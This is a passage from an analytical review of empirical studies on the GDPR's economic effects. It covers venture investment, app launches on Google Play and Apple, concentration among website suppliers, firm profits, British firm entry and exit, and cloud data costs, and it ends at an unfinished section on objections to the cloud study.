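An ordinary comparison of the exposed industries gives −20 − (+15) = −35. But European ventures also did worse in industries where the GDPR should matter little, with a difference of −5 − (+10) = −15. Something other than the law, such as a weaker European economy, probably held back all European ventures. Subtracting that general loss gives the triple difference, −35 − (−15) = −20.

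Using data from 2014 to 2019, Jin and colleagues found that rounds with American but no EU investors fell by 19.2% in exposed European industries, relative to the change predicted from the other three groups. They also followed established American investors over time and found that these investors led fewer European rounds and invested alone less often.

This estimate is better evidence than the earlier ones because it removes the effects of anything that affected all ventures in one region alike, such as a general boom in American venture capital, and of worldwide swings in enthusiasm for data businesses. A rival explanation would have to involve something that specifically affected data-heavy ventures in Europe at about the same time as the GDPR.

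Other explanations are still possible. American investors may have found unusually good data and software companies at home in 2018 and 2019, which would widen the gap between exposed industries in the two regions even without the GDPR. The European Commission's proposal to tax digital services, made in March 2018, two months before GDPR enforcement began, may also have discouraged investment. And if investors moved money from exposed to less exposed European industries, the comparison counts each such deal twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other.

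The triple difference can also understate the harm. If the GDPR deterred some investment in less exposed industries too, the method subtracts that effect from its estimate. This could matter, because in the June 2025 draft American-led deals fell by about 25% for data-related EU ventures and by about 15% for other EU ventures. The method doesn't measure how much of that 15% was due to the GDPR.

The 19.2% also does not measure lost funding. When an American investor who would have funded a startup alone brings in a German partner, the round drops out of the category that Jin and colleagues counted, but the startup still gets its money. The June draft found that Americans were joining more European-led rounds, so some of the 19.2% probably reflects Americans investing with European partners.

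### The American boom and the short window

Jia and colleagues warned in their 2018 draft that investors might have moved money from Europe to the United States, which would exaggerate the loss. A chart in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of the June draft, gives a rough idea of the size of this shift. American investors went from about 80 EU deals a month in 2014 to about 50 after enforcement began, while their deals in American ventures rose from about 200 to about 350. Even if all 30 missing European deals had gone to American startups, they would account for only a fifth of the American increase. Without them, the American figure would be 320 instead of 350, which would change the comparison by less than a tenth.

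The boom in American deals is a bigger concern, because Europe might not have had a similar one even without the GDPR. If American deals grow by 20% while European deals stay level, the method produces an estimated 17% decline in Europe.

A boom can't explain everything, however. The published study found a similar decline relative to the rest of the world, and European deals also seem to have fallen outright. IAPP's *Academic report*, a news item from the privacy professionals' association, reports a 36% drop in European investment alongside slight rises in the US and elsewhere. That figure is probably the change in monthly deals before statistical adjustments. The timing also fits the law. The June 2025 draft found no significant divergence between the two regions until enforcement began.

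Investors from the EU cut back on American ventures as well as European ones, which the GDPR doesn't easily explain unless the American ventures had European customers. These investors may have been retreating for other reasons, or the databases may have been missing more of their recent deals. In either case, the measured European decline would overstate the GDPR's effect. This is less of a problem for the finding about American investors, because they were doing more deals at home.

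The short window makes it hard to tell lost deals from delayed ones. If an investor waited nine months to see how regulators behaved and then invested, the deal would look lost in data that end in April 2019. The fading effect in the later study suggests that some deals were delayed in this way. None of the team's estimates goes beyond 2019, because the pandemic would have obscured any later effect of the law.

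European venture investment kept growing until 2021, so the GDPR did not cripple European venture capital. It may still have had a smaller effect, since investment might have grown faster without the law. The totals also depend on a few very large rounds for mature companies, so they could rise while young startups closed fewer small deals. By 2021, low interest rates and pandemic demand for digital services were also pushing up venture investment almost everywhere. The growth is therefore weak evidence on whether the early decline was 10% or 25%, or whether any of it lasted.

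### Outside checks

Independent evidence would be especially useful because one team produced nearly all of these estimates, with some industry-linked funding. Wagman disclosed support from Data Catalyst, a group with ties to the technology industry, for the 2018 draft, and Jia and Wagman both disclosed its support for the 2019 paper and the June 2025 draft. The disclosures don't show that anything is wrong with the results. But economists make many judgement calls in this kind of work, such as which deals to drop and which model to prefer, and the 2018 draft shows how much one of them can matter. Jia and colleagues have made replication files available through the journal, so others can test those choices for the published study.

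*Data Governance and Digital Development* (Min, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Vienna, is the closest thing to a replication. It uses annual OECD figures from 2015 to 2019 for venture investment in information and communication technology as a share of GDP, instead of commercial deal records. It compares 19 European countries that applied the GDPR with the US, Canada, Australia, Japan and Switzerland. Investment in the European group fell by 0.017 percentage points of GDP relative to the others. Min describes this as a 47% contraction, because the average across all 24 countries was 0.036% of GDP.

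A different source of data usefully points the same way, but the 47% figure should be treated with caution. There are only five control countries, so a boom in one could produce the whole result. If investment rose by 0.085 percentage points of GDP in one of them and stayed level in the other four, the control group's average would rise by 0.017 points, exactly the estimated effect. A rise of that size is quite possible, since the highest figure in the sample is 0.34% of GDP, and Min's graphs show investment climbing steeply in the control group after 2018. Min started the analysis in 2015 because the two groups' trends matched less well in 2014. Including 2014 reduces the estimate slightly, to 0.0155 points, and makes it less certain.

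The thesis therefore supports the direction of the effect found in earlier studies more than any particular estimate of its size. Like those studies, it covers no years after 2019.

### What a count of deals leaves out

Most new companies never raise venture capital, so a count of deals doesn't measure how many startups founders created. The closest measure in these studies is the number of rounds raised by ventures that had never raised money before. In the June 2025 draft, such rounds fell by about 23% for American lead investors and about 14% for European ones. Follow-on deals, in which an earlier lead investor came back, fell by less. This is decent evidence that new companies found it harder to raise their first outside money. Some may have grown more slowly, borrowed, or funded themselves from sales, and others may never have started.

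The databases assign each venture to the location of its headquarters, so a missing European deal doesn't always mean that a company was never started. A team from Lisbon that sets up its company in Boston counts as an American venture. This is still a loss for the European economy, but it supports the prediction that companies will move abroad rather than the prediction that a rule will leave users with fewer products.

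Estimates of lost jobs need even more assumptions. The 2018 draft's estimate of 3,604 to 29,819 jobs a year comes from dividing the missing investment by the amount that young ventures had raised per employee. The range is wide mainly because Crunchbase gives only rough staff numbers. The calculation also assumes that every missing dollar would have paid for jobs at the usual rate and that the people who would have held those jobs found no other work in the sector. Min looked at employment directly and found no clear change in the share of workers who were technology specialists, although a loss of a few thousand jobs could easily be too small to show in national figures.

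None of these studies measured products. A venture investor may fund a company years before it releases anything, and some funded companies never do. The missing deals could also have been better or worse than average. As Jia and colleagues acknowledged in 2018, society may gain if the companies that go unfunded would have done harm. Some data businesses also attracted more money after the GDPR. According to IAPP, investment in European startups that worked on privacy and data security rose by 50%.

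The data don't directly measure incumbents' market share, because they don't include sales figures. Fewer funded challengers could help established companies, but the effect might take years to appear, and it would depend on whether the startups that went unfunded would have competed with those companies or hoped to be bought by them. A study of exits (acquisitions and stock market listings) might have helped to settle this, but the researchers didn't attempt one because the pandemic began before most of the affected startups were old enough to be sold.

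## Apps and websites after the GDPR

A venture deal is only an early step towards a product. To find out whether users ended up with less choice or big companies gained an advantage, researchers have counted the apps in app stores and the outside companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and analytics. Both counts changed sharply around May 2018. The website studies give stronger evidence that the GDPR caused the change, but most of the change they measured had reversed by the end of that year.

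### The apps that disappeared

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, from July 2016 to October 2019. Because no complete catalogue of the store exists, they built their own by searching for every app they knew of, adding the similar apps that Google suggested, and repeating this until no new apps turned up. They then checked the whole list once a quarter.

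The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and lost almost a million of them, about 32%, by the end of 2018. In the second quarter of 2018, when enforcement began, 600,000 apps disappeared, compared with about 100,000 in a normal quarter. Developers also launched 47.2% fewer apps per quarter after enforcement began, though allowing for statistical error, the true fall could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%.

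Launches are harder to count than disappearances, because a new app can take months to show up in Google's suggestions. The researchers spotted only 44% of apps in the quarter of their launch, so a simple count would show launches falling towards the end of the data even if nothing had changed. To correct for this, they gave every app the same amount of time to be noticed. For example, they compared the number of apps launched in early 2017 and spotted within three months with the same count for early 2019. This works only if Google suggested new apps equally quickly in both periods, which it may not have, because it changed how its store ranked apps in June 2018. The drop itself is real, though, because AppBrain, an independent tracking service, also recorded a fall from about 200,000 launches a quarter to about 100,000.

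### Why lost launches matter more than lost apps

When a new law makes an existing app more expensive to run, the developer knows how many people use it and will drop it only if it has too few users to be worth the trouble. The apps that vanished around May 2018 fit this description. Together they had only about 3.3% of all usage, so most users probably never noticed they were gone.

Developers have to guess whether a new app will succeed. As a hypothetical example, suppose they would launch 1,000 apps without a law, 50 of which would become hits, and the law's costs stop half of the launches. If developers could foresee which apps would succeed, they would cancel 500 failures and users would still get all 50 hits. If they couldn't predict success at all, they would cancel hits and failures at the same rate, and users would unknowingly lose about 25 hits.

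Janßen and colleagues tested which case was closer to the truth by checking how many of the new apps became popular.

| Measure | Change after the GDPR |
|---|---|
| New apps | −47.2% |
| New apps that reached 10,000 installations | −43.7% |
| New apps that reached 100,000 installations | −40.0% |
| Usage of new apps, relative to the number of Android users | −45.3% |

Developers seem to have been poor at telling which apps would succeed, because the last three figures are nearly as large as the first. All four would be the same if success were completely unpredictable, and the last three would be much smaller than the first if it were fully predictable. Usage here means the number of new ratings an app received, because Google does not publish how much people use each app.

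To estimate what the missing apps would have been worth, the researchers built a structural model, a set of equations for how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them. It measures consumer surplus, the value that users get from apps beyond what they pay. The loss depends heavily on how easily users can replace a missing app with another one. The model expresses this as a number, σ, which runs from 0, where apps are only loose substitutes, to 1, where they are interchangeable. If a random share r of all apps remains, the share of consumer surplus that remains is roughly

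r<sup>1 − σ</sup>

With 52.8% of apps remaining and the estimated σ of 0.36, this comes to about 0.66, or a loss of about a third. The full model gives a loss of 32%. If apps were much closer substitutes, with a σ of 0.75, the loss would be only 13%.

The 32% loss is a long-run figure for a store in which every app dates from after the GDPR, and one in ten apps in the data was already almost four years old or older. It also assumes that developers know nothing about their apps' chances of success. The table suggests that they know a little, since launches of the most successful apps fell by less than launches overall. Janßen and colleagues found that a correlation of just 0.12 between an app's expected and actual quality would explain this and lower the estimated loss to 17.5%. This figure is less well known, but it fits the evidence on successful apps better.

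Neither figure includes any benefit from better privacy. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to the phone's location or contacts, fell from about 50% to 44%, though part of the drop continued an earlier trend. Janßen and colleagues use other researchers' estimates of how much people dislike such requests to value the improvement at $1.13 to $11.25 per user a year, against a loss of $28.74 from having fewer apps. This comparison is shaky. They say they don't rely heavily on their dollar estimates of consumer surplus, and a count of permissions leaves out what companies do with the data.

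An app store can also have too many apps, if the last ones to enter cost more to make than the value they add for users. According to the model, Google Play would have had too many before the GDPR if the real consumer surplus was less than 28% of the estimate. In that case, losing some launches would have been a gain.

### Google's own clean-up

Days after the working paper came out, the Oxford computer scientists Kollnig and Binns (2022) argued in a rebuttal, *Response*, that Google itself had removed many of the missing apps. Google had started to purge apps that were out of date or broke its privacy rules, and its review software was getting better at catching copies of popular apps.

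Daily figures suggest that the GDPR did not cause all of the fall in the number of apps on Google Play. The store lost 116,654 apps on 29 March 2018, almost two months before enforcement, and about half a million by the end of April. The total then held steady until 19 May, six days before enforcement began, and fell by another 750,000 by October. Tens of thousands of developers are unlikely to have withdrawn their apps on the same day, so the March drop looks like a decision by Google. The decline after 19 May fits the GDPR better, but quarterly data can't easily separate it from the earlier one.

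Janßen and colleagues concluded that Google's policy changes came either too early or too late to matter. Kollnig and Binns reply that Janßen and colleagues missed a December 2017 announcement that apps would soon have to work with recent versions of Android. However, two of the references Kollnig and Binns cite say this requirement applied to new and updated apps, starting in late 2018. It therefore can't explain why old apps vanished in the spring, although it may have discouraged some launches later in the year. Kollnig and Binns also infer that a privacy purge announced in early 2017 took place in 2018, because the number of apps didn't fall in 2017. That is plausible, but only Google could confirm it.

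Several patterns that seem to be effects of the GDPR could be explained equally well by Google purging apps. For example, 29.7% of the apps that asked for sensitive permissions disappeared within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the others, but Google had threatened to remove apps that asked for such permissions without a privacy policy. The apps that disappeared had also received fewer updates, as we would expect if Google was removing old ones.

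The researchers couldn't find a control group that would settle whether the GDPR caused apps to disappear. In the year after enforcement began, 42.1% of apps made in the EU disappeared, compared with 37.7% to 50% of apps from Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. A worldwide purge by Google is a simpler explanation for much of this pattern than the GDPR. The GDPR might have affected developers everywhere, since it covers any app with users in Europe, but a developer in India who didn't want to comply could have withdrawn from Europe and kept the app on sale at home. Europe brought in less than 18% of Google Play's revenue, yet the missing apps had disappeared from stores outside the EU as well.

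The researchers' own October 2019 survey of about 650 German developers also suggests a smaller effect. Only 6.5% had permanently deleted an app because of the GDPR, and 8.6% had decided not to launch one they had prepared. Developers who had left the business entirely may not have answered, so the real figures could be higher.

Kollnig and Binns's most important objection is that Apple's App Store, where Google's policies don't apply, shows no similar collapse. The number of apps there fell from 2.03 million to 1.96 million between the second and third quarters of 2018. This is good evidence against the idea that the GDPR drove out a third of all apps, but much weaker evidence about launches. If a store with 2 million apps gains and loses 200,000 every quarter, and launches then halve, the total falls by only 5% in the next quarter. Janßen and colleagues found that launches on Apple's store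 also fell by half, from about 200,000 a quarter in mid-2017 to about 100,000 in late 2018.

Joel Waldfogel, one of the paper's co-authors, relied on this point when he discussed the criticism a month later in a podcast interview, the Technology Policy Institute's *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation* (2022). He accepted that Google's clean-up had caused some of the earlier disappearances, but said they weren't very important because hardly anyone used those apps. He considered the fall in launches the real harm, and argued that Google's policies couldn't explain it because launches also fell at Apple, though he described the Apple data as fragmentary.

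The Apple figures rule out Google's policies as the only cause, but something other than the GDPR could have affected both stores. The app boom, for example, may have been ending by 2018. Kollnig and Binns note that Apple's store had shrunk by about 8% before enforcement began. Launches on both stores started to fall after mid-2017. Janßen and colleagues see this as developers preparing for the law, but developers on the online forums they searched hardly mentioned the GDPR until early 2018. Launches on Google Play kept falling, to about 60,000 a quarter in 2020. A fixed compliance cost should have lowered launches to a new level and left them there, so at least some of the decline probably had other causes.

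App launches fell by about half, and the missing apps would have included many popular ones. How much of that fall the GDPR caused is unknown. If the GDPR caused half of it, the formula above gives a long-run loss of about 16% instead of a third, and a smaller loss if developers have some foresight. The claim that the GDPR drove out a third of all apps is the weakest of the paper's main results and the least important for users.

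Whatever caused the fall, the argument about unpredictable success applies to any rule that makes small products more expensive to launch. A broad-duty rule for AI could do that, but SB 53 would not do so directly, because a developer who builds an app on someone else's model is far below its compute threshold.

### Websites drop their suppliers

Modern web pages rely on outside companies for advertisements, visitor statistics, videos and share buttons. When someone opens a page, their browser contacts these suppliers' servers, so researchers can see which suppliers the site uses. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded the suppliers of more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between 23 May and December 2018. They made their connection appear to come from France because the GDPR covers how sites treat users in the EU.

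The average site used 14.5 suppliers just before enforcement began and 12.4 a week after, a fall of 15%. About three quarters of the drop came within a few days of the deadline. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), the journal version of the study, reports the same 15%. The study has no control group either, but the timing makes up for much of that. It is hard to think of another reason why thousands of websites would remove suppliers in the same week and every type of supplier would lose customers except those that sell privacy compliance tools.

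The websites were more likely to keep their largest suppliers, so the market became more concentrated. The study measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. It ranges from near 0 for a market with many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. A supplier's market share is its share of all links between websites and suppliers, not of revenue.

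| Type of supplier | HHI before | HHI one week after | Change after one week | Change by the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |

The widely quoted 17% comes from the first row, which treats all suppliers as one market, even though a website can't use a video player in place of a tool that measures its visitors. The other rows are more useful for judging competition. Most of their indexes rose by far less than 17%. But audience measurement was already highly concentrated, and its index rose by 239 points. At the time, American regulators gave mergers extra scrutiny if they added more than 100 points to the index in such a market.

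The index doesn't change if every supplier loses the same percentage of its customers, so the increase means smaller suppliers lost proportionally more. Google's share of all links rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, and Facebook's rose from 3.4% to 3.6%. Both companies still lost customers; the share of websites that used Facebook's services, for example, fell from 49.8% to 45.0%. Without Google and Facebook, concentration among the remaining suppliers would have fallen by 6%.

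### Why websites kept Google

Google's advantage is clearest among websites that had used both its advertising platform and a rival, then dropped one. They kept Google in 98.9% of cases. In similar choices, websites kept Google's audience measurement service 93.5% of the time and Facebook 87.2% of the time.

Legal risk is one explanation. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, point out that under the GDPR a website may share responsibility for its suppliers' violations, and that users can sue the website for them. Websites therefore have a reason to use fewer suppliers and to prefer those that can afford good lawyers. The concentration index rose by 19.3% among suppliers that probably handled personal data and by only 5.6% among the others, which fits this explanation.

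Google may also have had better products. In 2018, Google and Facebook had not joined the advertising industry's shared system for passing on users' consent, so websites had to send consent to each separately. Sites kept using them despite the extra work, which suggests their services were hard to give up. But being the largest supplier didn't always help. Taboola led the small market for advertisements that look like articles, but won only 5 of 23 contests with its rivals.

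Consent played little part in the rise in concentration. Concentration rose by 19.8% among suppliers of websites with a consent tool or cookie notice and by 16.5% among suppliers of other websites. In both groups, the concentration index rose by 25 points.

If Google benefited because of legal risk, small suppliers would probably lose more business under an AI rule that makes customers such as banks or hospitals legally responsible for the AI they use than under one that puts duties only on the developers of large models.

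Legal risk may also explain why some foreign websites reacted more strongly than European ones. Sites with a small share of EU visitors cut about twice as many suppliers as sites with mostly EU visitors. Sites with no EU visitors, which the GDPR doesn't cover, cut fewer than those with a small share. Johnson and colleagues suggest that sites with a small share cut more because the maximum fine is tied to worldwide revenue, which makes it large relative to what they earn in Europe. These sites could show European visitors a simpler page and keep their earnings everywhere else. Under a law with similar fines, foreign developers of AI products might likewise hold back features in places where they have few customers.

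### How long the concentration lasted

By the end of 2018, the average website used as many suppliers as it had just before enforcement, and overall concentration was back where it had started. The GDPR may still have had a lasting effect. The number of suppliers per site had been growing by about 6% a year, and at that rate it would have reached about 15 by December, but the actual number was about 3% lower. Advertising also recovered less than other categories. Websites still used 6.3% fewer advertising suppliers than before the GDPR, and the concentration index for advertising was 6.3% higher.

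Weak enforcement is the most obvious reason for the recovery. Websites may have waited for the first fines and, when none came, added suppliers back. Some evidence supports this. Sites whose visitors came mainly from countries with stricter regulators added back fewer suppliers, though they had also cut fewer and the differences are modest. Consent tools explain less than 2% of the recovery.

The sudden drop and recovery may also reflect panic. A website owner who isn't sure what the law requires can remove a supplier in minutes and restore it later, after seeing what competitors consider safe. If so, uncertainty about the law caused the short-lived rise in concentration, but the data fit both explanations.

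Peukert and colleagues studied a broader sample of more than 110,000 websites over a longer period, from May 2017 to November 2018. They also found a sudden drop followed by a recovery, but the changes were smaller. Concentration rose by 1.7%, and Google's share of all links rose by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 3.1 points in the other study.

The tenfold difference probably comes mostly from where the researchers appeared to be browsing. Peukert and colleagues collected their data from computers in California, so they often saw the pages that websites show to Americans. About 62% of the websites they studied were also neither based in the EU nor aimed at Europeans. The 17% therefore describes what Europeans saw on popular websites in the first week, while the 1.7% is closer to a worldwide average. The second figure matters more to an investor in a small advertising company that operates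 worldwide.

Google's gains were also uneven. Its share rose by 1.4 percentage points in analytics and 0.4 points in advertising, where suppliers depend on personal data, but fell by 1.1 points in video players. At the end of the period, in November 2018, Google still had the largest gain in market share of any supplier, and several of its advertising competitors, such as AppNexus, were among the biggest losers. Google therefore kept some of its advantage for at least six months, though it was small.

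The broader sample also shows how far the GDPR reached beyond Europe.

| Website based in | Audience | Immediate fall in outside services used |
|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | 7.6% |
| EU | Elsewhere | 4.9% |
| Elsewhere | EU | 4.5% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | 2.2% |

The GDPR doesn't apply to the last group, yet these websites also cut back by 2.2%, some perhaps because they expected similar laws at home. This drop is a direct measurement of spillover. A researcher who used the last group as a control for the first would estimate an effect of 5.4%, understating the real one by more than a quarter. As a check, Peukert and colleagues looked at piracy websites, which have little reason to obey privacy law, and found no significant change. That makes a purely technical cause less likely.

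The two studies differ on which websites cut suppliers most. Johnson and colleagues found deeper cuts at sites with more visitors. In the broader sample, the cuts came mostly from sites outside the world's 1,000 most popular. The results may differ partly because the first study counts the suppliers each site removed, while the second measures percentage changes. A popular site that drops 3 of its 30 suppliers has cut more suppliers than a little-known site that drops 2 of its 10, but a smaller percentage of them. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that small websites had more difficulty with the GDPR.

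The GDPR achieved some of its aims. The use of services that set cookies, small files that can identify a returning visitor, fell by 10.4% among European websites with European audiences. Unlike the use of suppliers in general, it did not return to its earlier growth. New versions of the Safari and Firefox browsers began to block many of these cookies in September and October 2018, so the GDPR does not account for all of the later decline.

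### Trackers in apps, web traffic and the news

*Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns et al., 2021) compared nearly two million Android apps from before and after the law took effect, and found that tracking had changed little between 2017 and 2020. Trackers are pieces of other companies' software that collect data about an app's users. A few large companies, above all Google, dominated tracking at both dates, and concentration was almost the same. If the GDPR had permanently strengthened the largest data companies, we would expect concentration to have risen.

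This doesn't contradict the website studies. A researcher comparing a snapshot from 2017 with one from 2020 would miss any increase that lasted only a few months. Apps also change more slowly than websites, because a developer has to release a new version to remove a tracker. But the result makes it harder to argue that the GDPR gave large data companies a lasting advantage everywhere. It also weakens the idea that compliance forced most app developers to give up their usual sources of income, since most kept using the same trackers.

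Studies found that websites lost traffic after the GDPR, though the size of the loss is uncertain. Goldberg and co-authors found that recorded page views and online sales from EU users fell by about 12% after enforcement began, compared with the same period a year earlier. Part of the fall occurred because websites stopped recording the activity of users who refused consent. The rest may have occurred because advertising and marketing emails reached fewer people. A website that relies on such marketing to find its first customers would suffer more than one that people already know.

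Lower traffic or advertising income could eventually lead websites to publish less. Vincent Lefrere and co-authors tested this by comparing news and media websites in the EU with American ones. They found a small decline in pages viewed per visitor on the EU sites, but no statistically significant effect on the amount of new content published or on social media engagement with it. News sites depend on advertising and used many trackers, so they should have been among the first to suffer. They may have avoided greater harm because they kept using most of their advertising suppliers while regulators issued no fines. An established newspaper is also unlikely to close over a modest loss of income, and a study of existing news sites can't measure whether the GDPR prevented new ones from starting.

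## Company accounts, cloud records and patents

Unlike counts of apps and page views, company accounts measure how much money businesses lost, and they cover banks and factories as well as websites. Economists have looked for effects of the GDPR on whole firms using accounts, business registers, cloud-computing records and patents. They found mostly small effects on profits and costs, even though European firms seem to have cut back sharply on the data they store.

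### Profits and sales

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, examined the accounts of 276,638 firms with patents in 31 countries, from 2011 to 2020. They left out EU firms so that a weak European economy would be less likely to look like an effect of the GDPR. Firms outside the EU still have to obey the law if they sell to Europeans. They measured each firm's exposure by the share of output that its industry, in its country, sold to EU households in 2010. If Canadian software companies together sold 3% of their output to EU households, every Canadian software company counted as 3% exposed, including those with no European customers.

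After enforcement began, profits at technology firms (including software, telecoms and publishing) fell by 2.1% for each standard deviation of extra exposure, or roughly 5 percentage points more output sold to EU households. Sales at the more exposed firms did not change. Across all the industries in the data, which are mostly in manufacturing, neither profits nor sales clearly changed.

Steady sales suggest that the GDPR hurt these firms by raising their costs. If consent requests or weaker advertising had driven customers away, sales would have fallen too. The expense records partly support this. One-off expenses rose by about a fifth, which is consistent with firms paying for new systems and legal advice. Wage bills rose by about 10%, but operating expenses, which normally include wages, did not rise. These two results are hard to reconcile, but they come from different sets of firms because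 only about a third of the records include wages.

From 2019 the effect on profits was no longer statistically significant. Frey and Presidente think most of the costs were temporary, which is plausible if firms had to replace their systems only once. But the data include only half as many records for 2019 as for earlier years, and almost none for 2020, so a lasting effect could easily go undetected. Frey and Presidente also warn that their exposure measure may reflect something besides the GDPR, and don't claim to have proved that the law caused the loss.

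The results changed a great deal before publication. An earlier working paper, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), reported that profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% across all industries, and that small technology firms lost almost twice as much profit as the average firm. The draft included EU firms and counted sales to European businesses as well as to households. For the published version, Frey and Presidente dropped the EU firms and the sales to businesses, and added controls for worldwide trends in each industry. With these better tests they found no clear effect across all industries, so the 8% is no longer a good figure to cite. The 8% and the 2.1% use different scales, so we can't conclude that the effect shrank by three quarters.

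Koski and Valmari compared European firms directly with American ones in 2020, using the accounts of nearly 267,000 firms from 2014 to 2018. According to Johnson, they found no clear effect on profit margins overall, but a 1.9% reduction in information and communications, banking and other financial services. If that figure means percentage points, a 10% margin fell to 8.1%; if it means 1.9% of the margin, it fell to 9.8%. The data stop seven months after enforcement began, so they mostly capture the cost of preparing for the law. Still, both teams found losses only in industries that rely heavily on data, even though they used different comparison groups.

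Both teams also found signs that smaller firms did worse. According to Koski's *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (2025), Koski and Valmari found that margins fell more sharply at small and medium-sized firms in data-intensive industries. When Frey and Presidente sorted firms by number of employees, small firms' profits fell by about 2 percentage points more than large firms'. When they sorted by assets, only small firms had a clear loss, and sorting by sales showed no difference. They counted firms below the national average as small, and their database overrepresented large, old and productive firms. Few startups hold patents and file detailed accounts, so these results may not apply to a company in its first years.

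Johnson describes two other studies based on accounts. Yuan and Li found that European hospitals more dependent on data had lower operating revenue, relative to their assets, between 2016 and 2018. Maex found that the GDPR improved the quality of firms' internal information, which helped them turn their resources into sales, but that the burden of compliance outweighed this gain. Maex's result is a reason to doubt the Porter hypothesis, since firms got some of the benefit it predicts and still became less efficient.

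### New firms and closures in Britain

Company accounts don't cover companies that never opened. Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum (2022) looked for these missing companies by comparing British industries that had a larger share of the data protection regulator's enforcement cases with industries that had a smaller share. Johnson reports that in the more closely watched industries, the number of firms entering fell by 12% relative to the others, and the number leaving rose by 13%. Demand for workers with cybersecurity skills rose by 52%.

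These percentages are changes in yearly openings and closures, so the percentage change in the total number of firms is smaller. Suppose an industry has 10,000 firms, and 1,000 open and 1,000 close each year. With the estimated changes, 880 would open and 1,130 would close, so the industry would shrink by 2.5% a year. That loss would be minor over one year but serious over a decade.

Because all the industries are British, a shock that hit the whole country equally can't explain the difference. But regulators don't choose their cases at random. Struggling companies may neglect data security, attract complaints and then go out of business, with or without the GDPR. The comparison also leaves out any effect the law had on every industry alike. If the result reflects enforcement, large fines were probably not the reason, because the regulator rarely imposed them. An investigation or a warning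 may be enough to put off a small firm.

Kircher and Foerderer, also cited by Johnson, found that closures among American app startups rose only slightly after the GDPR.

### What firms stored in the cloud

The most detailed evidence on how firms changed their behaviour comes from a cloud provider, which Johnson identifies as Microsoft. Cloud providers rent out storage and computing power over the internet and keep exact records for billing. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024, revised February 2026), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues used these records to follow 37,304 firms. One of the four researchers works at Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in rules about data.

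One study compared firms that used only European data centres before the GDPR with firms that used only American ones, matching them by industry and by how much they already used the cloud. Restricting the sample this way excludes most multinationals, which makes the American group a cleaner control than in many other GDPR studies. Storage followed similar trends in the two groups from July 2015 until enforcement began, then diverged. By the second year, which ended in March 2020, European firms were storing 26% less data than they would have if they had kept pace with the American firms, and using 15% less computing.

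The 26% gap is between European firms and similar American ones, so it doesn't mean that European firms deleted a quarter of their data. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that European demand for cloud services quadrupled between 2018 and 2022. If American firms doubled their storage from 100 units to 200, a 26% gap would mean that the European firms grew from 100 to 148.

The gap could also have appeared because European firms moved their data to another provider or to their own machines. Demirer and colleagues found similar results when they excluded firms that used several cloud providers, and when they looked only at startups, which seldom own servers. But the sample includes only firms that were steady customers for a year starting in mid-2016, so it leaves out startups founded later, which had to build their products under the new law from the beginning.

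### How a 22% cost increase becomes less than 1%

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how much the GDPR added to the cost of holding data. No invoice lists this cost, so they inferred it from the way firms changed their mix of data and computing. When data becomes more expensive relative to computing, a firm that wants to keep its costs down will use less data for each hour of computing. In their model, the ratio of data to computing depends on the two prices like this:

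data ÷ computing = k × (price of data ÷ price of computing)<sup>−e</sup>

Here k is a constant that differs between firms, and e is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a firm can replace one input with the other. Demirer and colleagues estimated e from other price changes and found it to be low, between 0.32 in manufacturing and 0.44 in software. In other words, firms find it hard to make up for missing data with more computing. If e is 0.4, a 22% rise in the price of data reduces the ratio by only about 8%. An observed fall of 8% therefore implies a rise of about 22%, which is their average estimate. (An earlier version of the study by Demirer and colleagues put it at 20%, the figure that most other papers cite.)

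The GDPR raised the cost of each unit of data by an estimated 28% for software firms, 20% for other services and 15% for manufacturers. The increases were smaller for larger firms. This is some of the better evidence that small firms pay more to comply, because these increases are separate from the fixed costs that burden small firms anyway.

However, data makes up only 23% of the typical firm's combined spending on data and computing, and both are a small part of its total costs. A hypothetical firm can illustrate how this affects the 22%. It spends $10 million a year, including $1 million on data and computing, and has revenue of $11 million.

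| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | $230,000 | $281,500 | +22.4% |
| Computing | $770,000 | $770,000 | 0% |
| Data and computing together | $1,000,000 | $1,051,500 | +5.2% |
| All costs | $10,000,000 | $10,051,500 | +0.5% |
| Profit | $1,000,000 | $948,500 | −5.2% |

Demirer and colleagues calculated that firms' combined cost of data and computing rose by 3.9% on average. Total production costs rose by 0.62% for software firms, 0.16% for other services and 0.08% for manufacturers. Across all EU firms in the industries they studied, this adds up to €18.1 billion a year.

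A tiny increase in costs can reduce profit by a much larger percentage, as the last row of the table shows. At a firm with these margins, a cost increase of only about 0.2% would produce the 2.1% fall in profits that Frey and Presidente found. Their result is therefore compatible with the cloud study, although one covers non-EU firms and the other covers European ones. A firm that barely breaks even would lose a larger share of its profit. If the firm in the table had revenue of $10.1 million, the change would eliminate more than half of its $100,000 profit. This helps explain how a law that hardly affects the average firm could still stop many marginal products.

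These estimates also exclude fixed compliance costs, which matter most to startups, because Demirer and colleagues measured only the costs that grow with the amount of data. A fixed cost of $100,000 would raise the costs of a company that spends $2 million a year by 5%, ten times the increase in the table. An increase of less than 1% in production costs is therefore no evidence that the GDPR was cheap for small companies.

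### Objections to the cloud study

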